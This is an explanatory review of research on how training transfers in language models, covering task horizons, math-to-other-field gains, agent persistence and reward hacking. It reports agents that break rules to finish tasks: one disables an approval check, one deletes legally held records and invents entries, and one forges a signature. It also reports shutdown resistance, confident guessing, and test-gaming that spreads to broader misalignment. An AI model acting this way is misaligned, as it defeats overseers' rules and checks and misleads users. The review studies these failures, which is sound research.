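The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sinha and colleagues note that horizons on METR's software tasks were then doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

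Small gains in reliability could produce much of this growth. If each minute of human work counts as one step, a horizon of one hour means about one error in 87 steps, and a horizon of ten hours means about one in 870. These figures are only illustrative, since real steps differ in difficulty. Progress has been weaker on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them to be useful.

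Longer horizons could come from habits carrying over from short problems to long ones. They could also come from companies training models directly on longer tasks, pretraining them on more text, giving them better tools or letting them reason for longer. Outsiders can't separate these causes without knowing what the models trained on, and companies keep most of that secret. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

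A controlled experiment could answer this question. Researchers would train one copy of a base model by RLVR only on tasks that take people less than ten minutes, train a second copy with the same amount of computing on tasks of all lengths, and leave a third without RLVR. All three would attempt new tasks lasting from minutes to days, with the same tools and token limits. Hase and colleagues' ratio would measure how much of the benefit of training on all lengths can be gained by training on short tasks alone.

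How success declines with task length would help show what had carried over. If accuracy per step is a constant *p*, the logarithm of the success rate falls linearly with task length, with a slope of ln *p*. Greater reliability per step would make the line less steep, even at lengths the model had never practised, while a sudden drop would suggest that the model had changed its method. Researchers could also plant mistakes in a model's earlier work, as Sinha and colleagues did, and count how often each copy found and fixed them. They would have to repeat these tests with several base models, because Pang and Wang could study the loss of a good method in only one of the three they tried.

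## Do habits learned in mathematics carry to other fields?

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Alex Wei, one of the researchers behind it, said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that they had used general-purpose methods "in the hope that they'll also apply to domains beyond math". The model had offered no answer to the sixth problem, and Wei wanted models to admit when they don't know the answer to everyday questions too.

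OpenAI could use the same training methods in law or biology, with new problems and new ways of grading them. Hsu said the company was already applying them outside mathematics. Reusing the methods doesn't require a model to carry over anything it learned in mathematics. A stronger claim would be that practice at mathematics itself makes a model better at law or biology. Researchers can test this by training a model in one field and testing it in others, and several groups have done so with small open models.

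### After training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open reasoning models with the models their developers had started from. They used four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning, such as programming and planning, and four that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage. For each test they calculated the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the starting score. They then averaged the gains within each group and compared them:

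transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

If a model's mathematics score rises from 40% to 60%, the relative gain is 50%. If its programming score rises from 50% to 55%, the relative gain is 10%, and the index for programming is 20. A negative index means the model improved at mathematics and got worse at the other tasks.

Huan and colleagues concluded that most models that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains to other fields. They list results for 15 models on both reasoning tasks outside mathematics and tasks that need little reasoning. Fourteen improved on the reasoning tasks, but 10 got worse on the others. Those 10 were all nine models fine-tuned on example solutions and one of the six trained by reinforcement learning.

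These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They took Qwen3-14B-Base and 47,000 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned one copy to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and trained another by RLVR for 140 steps. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | Before | After imitation | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
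| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The RLVR model's index was +79.6 for other reasoning tasks and +29.3 for tasks that need little reasoning. The imitation model's figures were +68.6 and −41.2, respectively.

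The planning test inflates the indices for other reasoning. The RLVR model's score on it rose sixfold, while its relative gains on the other three tests in the group were between 7% and 37%. Without the planning test, the RLVR model's index is about 15 and the imitation model's is about zero. The RLVR model's starting score of 10.7% on the planning test was lower than random guessing should score on a multiple-choice test, so at least part of the rise probably came from the model learning to answer in a form that the scoring program could read.

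The same problem may exaggerate the harm from imitation. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. The imitation model's score of 2.3% suggests that it had mostly stopped giving readable answers. The gain in programming is more convincing, since a program has to run correctly to pass. Transfer also depends on the model. Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on many tests after the same training.

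### Why imitation does more damage

RLVR changed the model's behaviour much less than imitation did. Huan and colleagues asked both trained models to write a resignation email, then checked which tokens had moved up or down the base model's ranking of likely next tokens. Only 14 tokens had moved in the RLVR model's email. In the imitation model's email, 158 had moved, including many instances of "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". The habit of second-guessing had carried over to a task where it was no use. This is a single example, but it suggests that habits strengthened by RLVR may be less likely than habits copied from a teacher to spread to tasks where they don't help.

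The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts, as the main cause of better transfer. The benefit appeared with both reward-based and supervised learning. A likely reason is that a model's own attempts are already fairly probable, so making them more probable changes less of its other behaviour.

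Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, tested five skills separately: calculating, recalling facts, listing cases, simulating a process and finding errors. To test error-finding, they gave the model a problem with a slightly corrupted solution to correct. They used Huan and colleagues' 14-billion-weight models and repeated the training on smaller ones. In a model with 4 billion weights, imitation roughly tripled the score for finding errors in mathematics but pushed listing and simulation below their starting levels. RLVR produced a more even profile. Both kinds of training transferred weakly to tasks that need little reasoning.

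Each method had changed about 98% of the larger model's weights, by almost the same total amount, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference. The results for the 14-billion-weight models don't independently confirm Huan and colleagues' findings, because both come from the same trained models.

### Training on other fields

If practice in one field teaches general habits, it should help with most other fields. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, tested this by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, with 5,000 problems in each field. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table below gives each copy's final accuracy, in per cent, and the range of scores at the first training step.

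| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 36–42 | 8–11 | 20–22 | 2–3 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 19.6 | 30.3 | 5.9 |
| Science | 62.6 | 36.9 | 25.9 | 3.9 |
| Logic | 60.6 | 21.5 | 97.7 | 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 58.4 | 29.2 | 32.9 | 29.0 |

Training on problems about liars and truth-tellers raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did. But training on mathematics did little for logic, and almost no training except on puzzles helped with puzzles. A general habit of careful reasoning could explain this pattern only if it helped far more with mathematics than with logic. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that pretraining had included so much mathematics that almost any reinforcement learning could bring out the model's mathematical ability.

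The model's gains were also easy to lose. Further training on mathematics lowered the science model's accuracy on science from 38.3% to 25.4%, although training in the opposite order did no such harm.

### Five explanations for a gain

A higher score in a new field can have several causes, and each calls for a different control.

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has learned to present answers in a readable format | Show the untrained model an example, or teach it the format first |
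| It writes more, or finishes within the token limit more often | Compare scores at several limits and count unfinished answers |
| Training has brought out knowledge from pretraining | Test skills that pretraining covered poorly |
| It saw the test problems in pretraining | Use newly written or randomly generated problems |
| It has learned a general strategy | Compare the steps of its reasoning before and after training |

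**Answer format**

Yang and colleagues' science test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The copies trained on mathematics and logic roughly doubled their scores or more but still finished below 25%, so the gains can't show that they became better at science.

A study that trained a model on just one problem provides a useful control. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, repeated a single mathematics problem throughout 140 steps of RLVR on Qwen2.5-7B. They also tested the untrained model with one such problem as an example in its prompt. These are the results for a prealgebra problem:

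| Subject | Untrained | Example in the prompt | Trained on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20.4 | 22.3 | 38.0 |
| Physics | 4.4 | 11.2 | 17.4 |
| Biology | 5.1 | 40.3 | 51.7 |
| Average of all subjects | 6.4 | 19.4 | 29.2 |

The example alone produced more than half of the average gain. It produced about three quarters of the gain in biology, but only about a tenth in mathematics. The gains outside mathematics were therefore much more likely to come from learning the answer format. These shares only approximate the effect of format, because an example can also convey other things, such as a way of setting out the reasoning.

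Researchers can also teach the answer format before reinforcement learning begins. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the base model scored 13% on MATH-500, largely because it ignored the required answer template. Fine-tuning on examples of a different mathematical task taught it the template and raised its score to 55%, and RLVR on that task then raised it to 65%. Format explains much of the first increase but should explain little of the second, because the model had already learned the template. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) also cites earlier work in which part of the gain remained after researchers controlled the prompt format.

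In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, one on 100 games, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. They then tested each copy on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks. With a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, the untrained model got 56.0% right. Training on programming raised this to 59.0%, mathematics to 62.3% and games to 63.5%.

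The games model improved even though its average answer fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, so longer reasoning can't explain the gain. But the share of answers that hit the length limit also fell, from 22.6% to 6.5%, and finishing more answers could account for much of the 7.4-point improvement. Learning when to stop is also a habit that carried over from the games, though it is nearly the opposite of persistence.

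The advantage of games over mathematics is less certain, because it was only 1.2 points, each condition had a single training run, and mathematics training did better at limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. The model trained on games also showed no clear gain on competition mathematics (78.6% before training and 78.4% after) or on two tests of real software repairs.

**Knowledge from pretraining.** A model that answers more biology questions correctly after practising one prealgebra problem must be using knowledge it already had, because the problem contains no biology. Li, Huang and colleagues also invented a problem that combined several sciences, and training on it worked better than training on the ordinary mathematics problems. The task is to find how many photons it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a piece of DNA. The answer key gives two, but by the problem's own figures two photons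 supply only 598.5 of the 600 kilojoules per mole needed, so the correct answer is three. The improvement is therefore very unlikely to have come from learning the right answer.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did. If chat training works almost as well, much of the gain in mathematics can't depend on habits specific to solving mathematics problems. Gains on open-ended requests required the scoring model, and training with a verifier plateaued regardless of the prompts.

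Yang and colleagues' logic results also fit this explanation, but the team didn't examine Qwen's pretraining data. Solving the islander problems might instead require a method that the other fields don't teach.

**Contaminated tests.** Models may have read public test problems and their answers during pretraining. Comparing copies of the same base model doesn't fully correct for this, because further training could make a memorised answer easier to retrieve. Models are unlikely to have memorised the exact answers to randomly generated problems, like those in Reasoning Gym, but Creus Castanyer and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may overlap with the pretraining data. None of these experiments compares models that saw the test problems with models that didn't, so contamination remains the least tested of the five explanations.

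### Following a habit from puzzles to mathematics

The best evidence for a general strategy comes from researchers who examined the reasoning as well as the scores. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo3-7B, an open model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics problems. The model could solve almost none of the puzzles at first, so they fine-tuned it on correct solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with partial credit for partly completed puzzles.

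They tested the model on 100 very hard olympiad problems, giving it 32 attempts at each. The share it solved at least once rose from 16% to 23% after fine-tuning and to 29% after reinforcement learning. They also tried a version of the reinforcement learning that gave extra reward for correct solutions the fine-tuned model would have been unlikely to write, and the share reached 36%.

To find out what had changed, they divided the model's reasoning into short passages and trained a classifier to label each one. The nine labels were planning, setting up notation, listing cases, proposing a hypothesis, computing, checking, backtracking, summarising and other. These are the average numbers of passages per attempt at the olympiad problems:

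| Element | Before | After fine-tuning on puzzles | After ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 0.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Proposing a hypothesis | about 0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Backtracking | about 0 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The habit of checking clearly carried over from puzzles to mathematics. Checking became much more common, and neither answer format nor memorised test answers can explain the increase. It began before reinforcement learning, when the model was imitating DeepSeek's solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning then produced longer unbroken runs of setting up, computing and checking, while backtracking fell by 80%. In Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiments, by contrast, reinforcement learning had strengthened both backtracking and checking.

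Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once the model can usually recognise a good approach to a puzzle, it earns more reward by following that approach than by looking for alternatives. A reward bonus restored much of the lost backtracking and hypothesising, and the model solved more problems. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on easy problems can therefore weaken the habit of looking for alternatives, which a model needs when its first approach to a harder problem fails.

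Some of the first seven-point gain may have come from the mathematical training of the teacher, DeepSeek, rather than from the puzzles. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that a student model could pick up a teacher's mathematical ability even when the two worked only on programming, science or instruction-following questions. However, the teacher in that study guided the student's own attempts, whereas Maniparambil and colleagues used solutions the teacher had written. This concern about the teacher doesn't apply to the later gains, but the test had only 100 problems, so the six points from ordinary reinforcement learning represent just six more problems solved.

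### What remains, and what it implies for larger models

The gains are modest after applying the available controls for format. RLVR on one prealgebra problem raised scores by about 10 points more, on average, than putting an example in the prompt. Reinforcement learning on counterexamples added 10 points after the model had learned the answer template. In the puzzle study, reinforcement learning added 6 or 13 points, depending on the bonus used. These figures come from different tests and still include gains from drawing out knowledge the model acquired in pretraining. Only the puzzle study also tracked particular habits in the new field.

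The transfer is also limited to some skills. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for proving results from textbooks. It became 4.5 points better at reasoning with specialist knowledge in other subjects, but worse than the original model at carrying out prescribed procedures, possibly because the training rewarded finding a valid derivation rather than following every instruction.

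Frontier models differ from the models in these experiments in ways that could make transfer smaller or larger. They already follow answer formats reliably, so they have much less to gain from learning those formats. But companies train them for far longer than the 100 to 140 steps typical of these experiments, and new strategies sometimes appear only after thousands of steps. Companies also train them on many fields at once, which makes it hard to tell whether a skill carried over from mathematics or came from direct practice.

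The small models also show no trend that researchers could extend to larger ones. Huan and colleagues list three Qwen2.5 models from the same project, all trained by reinforcement learning. The index for other reasoning was 93.7 for the model with 1.5 billion weights, 10.0 for the one with 7 billion and 59.9 for the one with 14 billion. Another project's model with 32 billion weights scored 15.8, and it was the only one of the six reinforcement-learning models to get worse on tasks that need little reasoning. To measure the effect in a frontier model, a company would have to train one copy on mathematics alone and compare it with the same model before that training.

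## What persistence does when a task cannot be finished as asked

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that hard tasks require tenacity, so training for success should produce it. Current agents show some tenacity, but it is less reliable than this argument might suggest. It can also do harm when the only way to finish a task is to break a rule.

### Whether agents keep going

In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep going until they finish a set amount of simple work. In the main part of their benchmark, PushBench, an agent has to find a given number of items in a software project, such as source files or pages of documentation that match a description. A program checks each submitted item, and the agent succeeds only if it collects the full number of different valid items. Each item is fairly easy to find, so agents that fail have mostly stopped early or lost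 track.

Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI running GPT-5.4, each completed seven of nine tasks that asked for 50 items, but only three of nine that asked for 100. Telling them to keep a progress checklist did not change these results.

Stopping early explains only part of the problem. In a simpler setup with GPT-5.4, the agent's lack of a record of its progress mattered more than its lack of persistence. It completed six of 36 tasks, stopped too soon on 21 and ran out of steps on nine. When software prevented it from stopping early, it completed only two more, because it mostly resubmitted items it had already found. When the software also tracked its submissions and searches and steered it towards new ones, it completed 28 of the 36.

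Some later models seem to keep going without such help. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes models that rarely gave up on apparently impossible tasks and often turned to out-of-bounds methods as they kept trying.

### Finishing by breaking a rule

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks that they could not complete legitimately. In one, the agent had to shrink a collection of records below a size limit, but the collection was still too large after it deleted everything it was allowed to, and the remaining records were under a legal hold. In another, it had to release new software without the release manager's required approval. In the third, it had to send a partner a customer list that included people whose details a privacy policy barred it from sharing. In each case, the agent could stop and report the problem.

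To make the agents more persistent, the researchers instructed them to see the task through. Whenever an agent tried to stop with the task unfinished, it also received an automatic message to keep going, up to six times. Across four models, the share of runs with a violation rose from 29.2% to 58.3%. Some agents switched off the check that blocked the software release. One deleted records under legal hold, then restored their entries in the index with invented details.

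The same pressure helped on problems the agents could solve legitimately. On ten difficult optimisation problems, it raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%, while the agents made about two and a half times as many tool calls. Developers therefore have good reason to make agents persistent.

Lee and colleagues also added scripted users, who replied whenever the agent finished a step of its plan or tried to stop. These are the violation rates, in per cent:

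| Condition | Three open models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No added persistence, no user | 38.9 | 0.0 |
| Added persistence, no user | 68.8 | 27.1 |
| Added persistence, silent user | 47.2 | 16.7 |
| Added persistence, user who says to continue | 48.6 | 6.2 |
| Added persistence, user who expresses trust | 65.3 | 6.2 |
| Added persistence, user who asks why | 41.7 | 2.1 |

When the user asked for the basis of each step, the open models broke rules about as often as they had without added persistence. A silent user was nearly as effective, with 68 violations in 144 runs compared with 60 for the user who asked. All the runs with users also included an approval step that paused the agent before its first change to a file or database, and this pause may account for much of the improvement. The user's wording made the clearest difference when it expressed trust, with the open models breaking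 rules almost as often as they did with no user.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the one commercial model, committed 13 violations in 48 runs with added persistence and no user. Eleven were in the records task and none were in the software release. The pressure to finish did not make it break every rule that blocked the task.

### Rules that agents read and then broke

In a larger study, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested 12 open models on 97 scenarios set in seven simulated organisations. Each scenario had three versions. In one, the rule appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. In another, the user stated the same rule in the request. The third had no rule and served as a control. Wherever there was a rule, the agent could not fully complete the task without breaking it, and nobody was available to approve an exception. The average violation rates were:

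| Where the rule appeared | Without added persistence | With added persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Persistence increased violations in both cases, but the location of the rule had a larger effect. The agents had usually seen the rule they broke. When persistence was added, the rule had appeared in the agent's tool results before the agent first used a work tool in 98.3% of violations of document rules. In 87 of 98 such violations sampled, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule.

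In one scenario, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. Google's Gemma 4 12B tried to sign in someone else's name. When the tool rejected this, the model stopped and reported that a signature was missing. After a second reminder to keep going, it made the payment through an exception meant for payments returned by a bank. When the user stated the signature rule in the request, the model obeyed it through six reminders.

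Half of the additional violations happened before the agent received any reminder, so the opening instructions to finish were enough to cause them. Giving agents extra turns without telling them to continue made no significant difference in 23 of 24 combinations of model and rule position. The additional violations therefore seem to come from the instruction to finish rather than from the extra turns.

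Models varied widely around these averages. Without added persistence, six of the 12 broke document rules in at least half of their runs, while the other six did so in 6.2% or fewer. GLM 5.3 had the lowest rate, which rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% with added persistence, even though its median number of tool calls rose from 30 to 65. It took the corresponding action in 94.3% of runs in which no rule forbade it, so its low rate wasn't simply due to reluctance to act. An agent can therefore work much longer when told to and still rarely break rules, at least in ordinary office tasks. These results don't show whether the same is true of work as hard as curing cancer.

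### Persistence that comes from training

Both of these studies added persistence through instructions and software. They show its effects, but not whether practice on easy problems produces it. Testing that requires comparing a model before and after training.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics problems that all had answers. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. The researchers then tested them on unanswerable mathematics problems and on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. After training, each model replied "I don't know" to at most 8% of these mathematics problems and at most 16% of the factual questions. In some cases, training had reduced the rate of such replies by more than 80%.

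In one problem, a trained model had to find which number someone had erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers, without being given the list's starting number. The model assumed that the list contained 18 numbers and answered 37.

The reward accounts for this behaviour. Suppose the model sees a probability *q* that a problem has no answer, and would solve it with probability *p* if it does have one. If training also rewards "I don't know" on unanswerable problems, the average rewards are:

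- saying "I don't know": *q*
- attempting an answer: (1 − *q*) × *p*

Suppose a model gets the same reward for solving a problem as for admitting ignorance when the problem has no answer. If its guesses are right half the time on problems that have answers, admitting ignorance earns more on average once over a third of all problems have none. But when every training problem has an answer, admitting ignorance never earns anything, so any guess with some chance of being right does better.

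Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to those. Qwen2.5-7B gave this reply to 81% of the problems in one test of unanswerable mathematics and to 94% of the unanswerable factual questions, up from 1% on both. Two other models improved about as much, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, improved far less. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 0 to 8 percentage points on five tests of answerable mathematics. No test included answerable factual questions, so the model may also have stopped answering some it could have got right.

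This is good evidence that practice on solvable problems can teach a model not to give up, and that the habit spreads beyond mathematics. It also suggests that developers can teach a model when to give up without making it much less capable, though Yudkowsky and critics dispute this. But the models in this experiment learned to produce an answer, not to work for hours, and a confident guess may take less effort than finding out that a problem is impossible.

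In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with more steps. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning in simulations of household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They then took situations from partway through a task and replaced only the task description, so that the original next action was now wrong. For example, an agent might be on a product page where the old task called for the blue version and the new task called for the red one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model still took the old action.

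| Simulation | Before training | After ordinary training | After modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 1.4 | 12.6 | 8.6 |
| Science experiments | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Online shopping | 10.0 | 34.8 | 28.4 |

Ordinary training also shifted the model's attention from the task description to its current observations. Attention here means the weight the network gives to each earlier token as it writes, which is only a rough guide to the information it uses. The modified training made some low-scoring responses less likely under a second, similar task as well as the original. This partly prevented the problem and raised success on unfamiliar kinds of task by 4.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

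An agent that wanted to finish its task, in Soares's sense, would change its actions when the task changed. The agent that Liu and colleagues tested often continued with a familiar sequence of steps, which looks more like habit than a drive to finish. Habit could still lead an agent to break a rule if it no longer checked what the user had asked for. But they tested reinforcement learning on only one small model, and none of the training tasks were mathematics. Fine-tuning the same model on example actions had an even larger effect in the household and science simulations, so the problem isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

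### A learned drive or a misread instruction

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models obstructed a shutdown to finish a task. The researchers had guessed that this behaviour came from training on mathematics and coding. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that the behaviour disappeared in the models it tested once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

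One reader objected that a clear instruction might outweigh a model's tendency to finish a task but not remove that tendency. Good behaviour under clear instructions would then show only that the model's tendency to obey was stronger.

A training experiment could help show whether a model persists because of a learned drive or because it misread an instruction. Researchers would start with three copies of a model that can already follow instructions and use tools. The first would get no further training. The second would be trained by RLVR on easy mathematics and programming problems that all have solutions. The third would get the same amount of training, but 10% of its problems would be impossible, and it would be rewarded for recognising them. All three would then attempt office tasks like those in *Unfinished-Bench*, with nothing in the instructions or software urging them to continue.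 In some versions, the user would say that the rule takes priority over the task, and in others the user would leave this unclear.

If training on solvable problems mainly causes models to misread instructions, the second copy should break more rules than the first when the priority is unclear, but not when the user has made it clear. If training creates a drive to finish, some of that difference should remain even when the priority is clear. The third copy would show whether including a few impossible problems in training is enough to prevent the effect. Researchers would also need versions of the tasks without a rule, because a less capable copy might break fewer rules only because it doesn't get far enough to break them.

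A weak drive might still disappear under a clear instruction, so the researchers should also have the user cancel some tasks halfway through. If the agent continues after a clear cancellation, ambiguity in the request would not easily explain it, but inertia could. To test for inertia, the user could replace the task with a different one that the agent can complete legitimately. An agent driven to finish whatever the user assigns should switch to the new task, while one acting from inertia would carry on with the old steps. An agent driven to finish the original task could also carry on, but it should look for another way to finish when something blocks those steps.

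## Whether shortcuts learned on simple tasks spread

An agent that keeps looking for a way to finish a task may find one that satisfies the checker without doing the work. For example, it might make a program exit before its tests run, so that no test can fail. If training rewards this, the agent will do it more often on the training tasks, and the habit may also spread to other tasks.

| What spreads | Example |
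|---|---|
| The same trick on new tasks | The model makes other programs exit early |
| New tricks | Where exiting early is impossible, it copies the expected answers out of the tests |
| Misconduct of other kinds | It deceives a user about something unrelated to programming |

A model can repeat a trick on another task just by remembering the technique. If it finds new tricks, that suggests it is generally ready to exploit the checks on its work. If it misbehaves in other ways, that suggests training has changed its character.

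### New tricks on new tasks

In 2024, Denison and colleagues gave early evidence that reward hacking encouraged by some tasks can spread to unrelated ones (recounted in Vaid, 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on a large set of cheats that were harmless in themselves. According to Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the models then cheated in new settings, and in some cases they also behaved harmfully in ways unrelated to cheating.

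Most of Taylor and colleagues' training examples were cheats, a far higher proportion than a model would normally see. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a much lower proportion in *Countdown-Code*. They put the Countdown number puzzle into two files, one with the numbers and target and one with the code that checks the answer. The model can edit both, so it can pass the check by solving the puzzle, changing the target to a number it can reach, or rewriting the check to accept anything. The researchers rewarded whatever passed the check and separately recorded whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

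Eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, and two learned to cheat. The others got better at the puzzles without cheating. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only solutions that passed the check. o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, so fewer than 200 of these solutions (1.2%) were cheats. The fine-tuned models hardly ever cheated at first. During reinforcement learning, however, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B climbed to between 80% and 90%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

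The habit also carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. The researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a language model flagged as cheating rose from 3% before any training to 38% afterwards for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for a related model specialised in code. Qwen2.5-7B had learned to rewrite the check on Countdown, but on HumanEval the models mostly copied expected values from the visible tests into their programs. When the researchers penalised cheating heavily during the Countdown training, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate on HumanEval was 15%, so rewarded cheating probably caused much of the increase.

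*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model trained on shortcuts learns to treat the grader as separate from the task, and then looks for whatever the grader doesn't check. This would explain why the shortcut changed. However, the models occasionally copied test values before training, so reinforcement learning may have made that shortcut more frequent without teaching them to look for new ones.

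### From cheating to other misconduct

Evidence that cheating leads to other kinds of misconduct is less consistent. Wang and colleagues had found broad misalignment after training on insecure code and other wrong answers. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks, the model gave no misaligned answers on their main measure. However, the "toxic persona" feature inside it became more active, which they took as a possible early warning.

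MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a much larger effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with loopholes, taken from the company's production training. Jose and Stastny explain in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) that the models had help finding the loopholes. Hints in the prompt described the possible hacks, and models were also trained on synthetic documents about reward hacking. In some tests unrelated to the training tasks, models that had learned to cheat went on to help malicious users, reason about harmful goals and work against human oversight. Of the remedies the Anthropic team tried, inoculation prompting stopped this spread most reliably.

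Because that study used Anthropic's own models and training tasks, outsiders couldn't repeat it exactly. Jose and Stastny built an open version with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 programming problems. They made the tests wrong, so that correct code would fail and only cheating could earn the reward. They also told the model about tricks such as exiting early and copying the expected outputs. Training took a single pass through the problems, in 24 steps, and by the end the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

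The researchers then combined ten measures of misalignment into one score. Eight came from simulated conversations that a second model conducted and graded, and two came from scenarios in which the model could gain something by harming people. The score rose as the model learned to cheat, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to. This makes it unlikely that the reinforcement learning itself, or the mere mention of hacks in the prompt, caused the increase.

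Two groups have now found the effect with different models, but that doesn't mean all cheating will produce it. Wang and colleagues' model imitated examples of cheating, while the other two groups rewarded models for their own cheats. The studies also used different models and tests.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes it when the model is in use. A harmless example shows how it works. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to short mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. They then repeated the training with the line "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When tested without that line, the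 new model answered in English, but often still in capitals.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change in general. The arithmetic of fine-tuning supports this, because training pushes a token's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.95 for a Spanish word with a probability of 5%, but only 0.1 if the instruction raises that probability to 90%. The instruction doesn't make the capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn them.

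Another reason, on the persona account, is that a conscientious character will probably also cheat when the prompt asks it to, so rewarding the cheat barely favours a malicious character over a conscientious one.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists several training instructions about reward hacking. The most permissive tells the model to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", because this helps the developers find faults in their tests. The harshest says that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks. If the persona account is right, the harsh wording could backfire, because a model that cheats anyway and earns a reward is rewarded for acting as the character the instruction describes.

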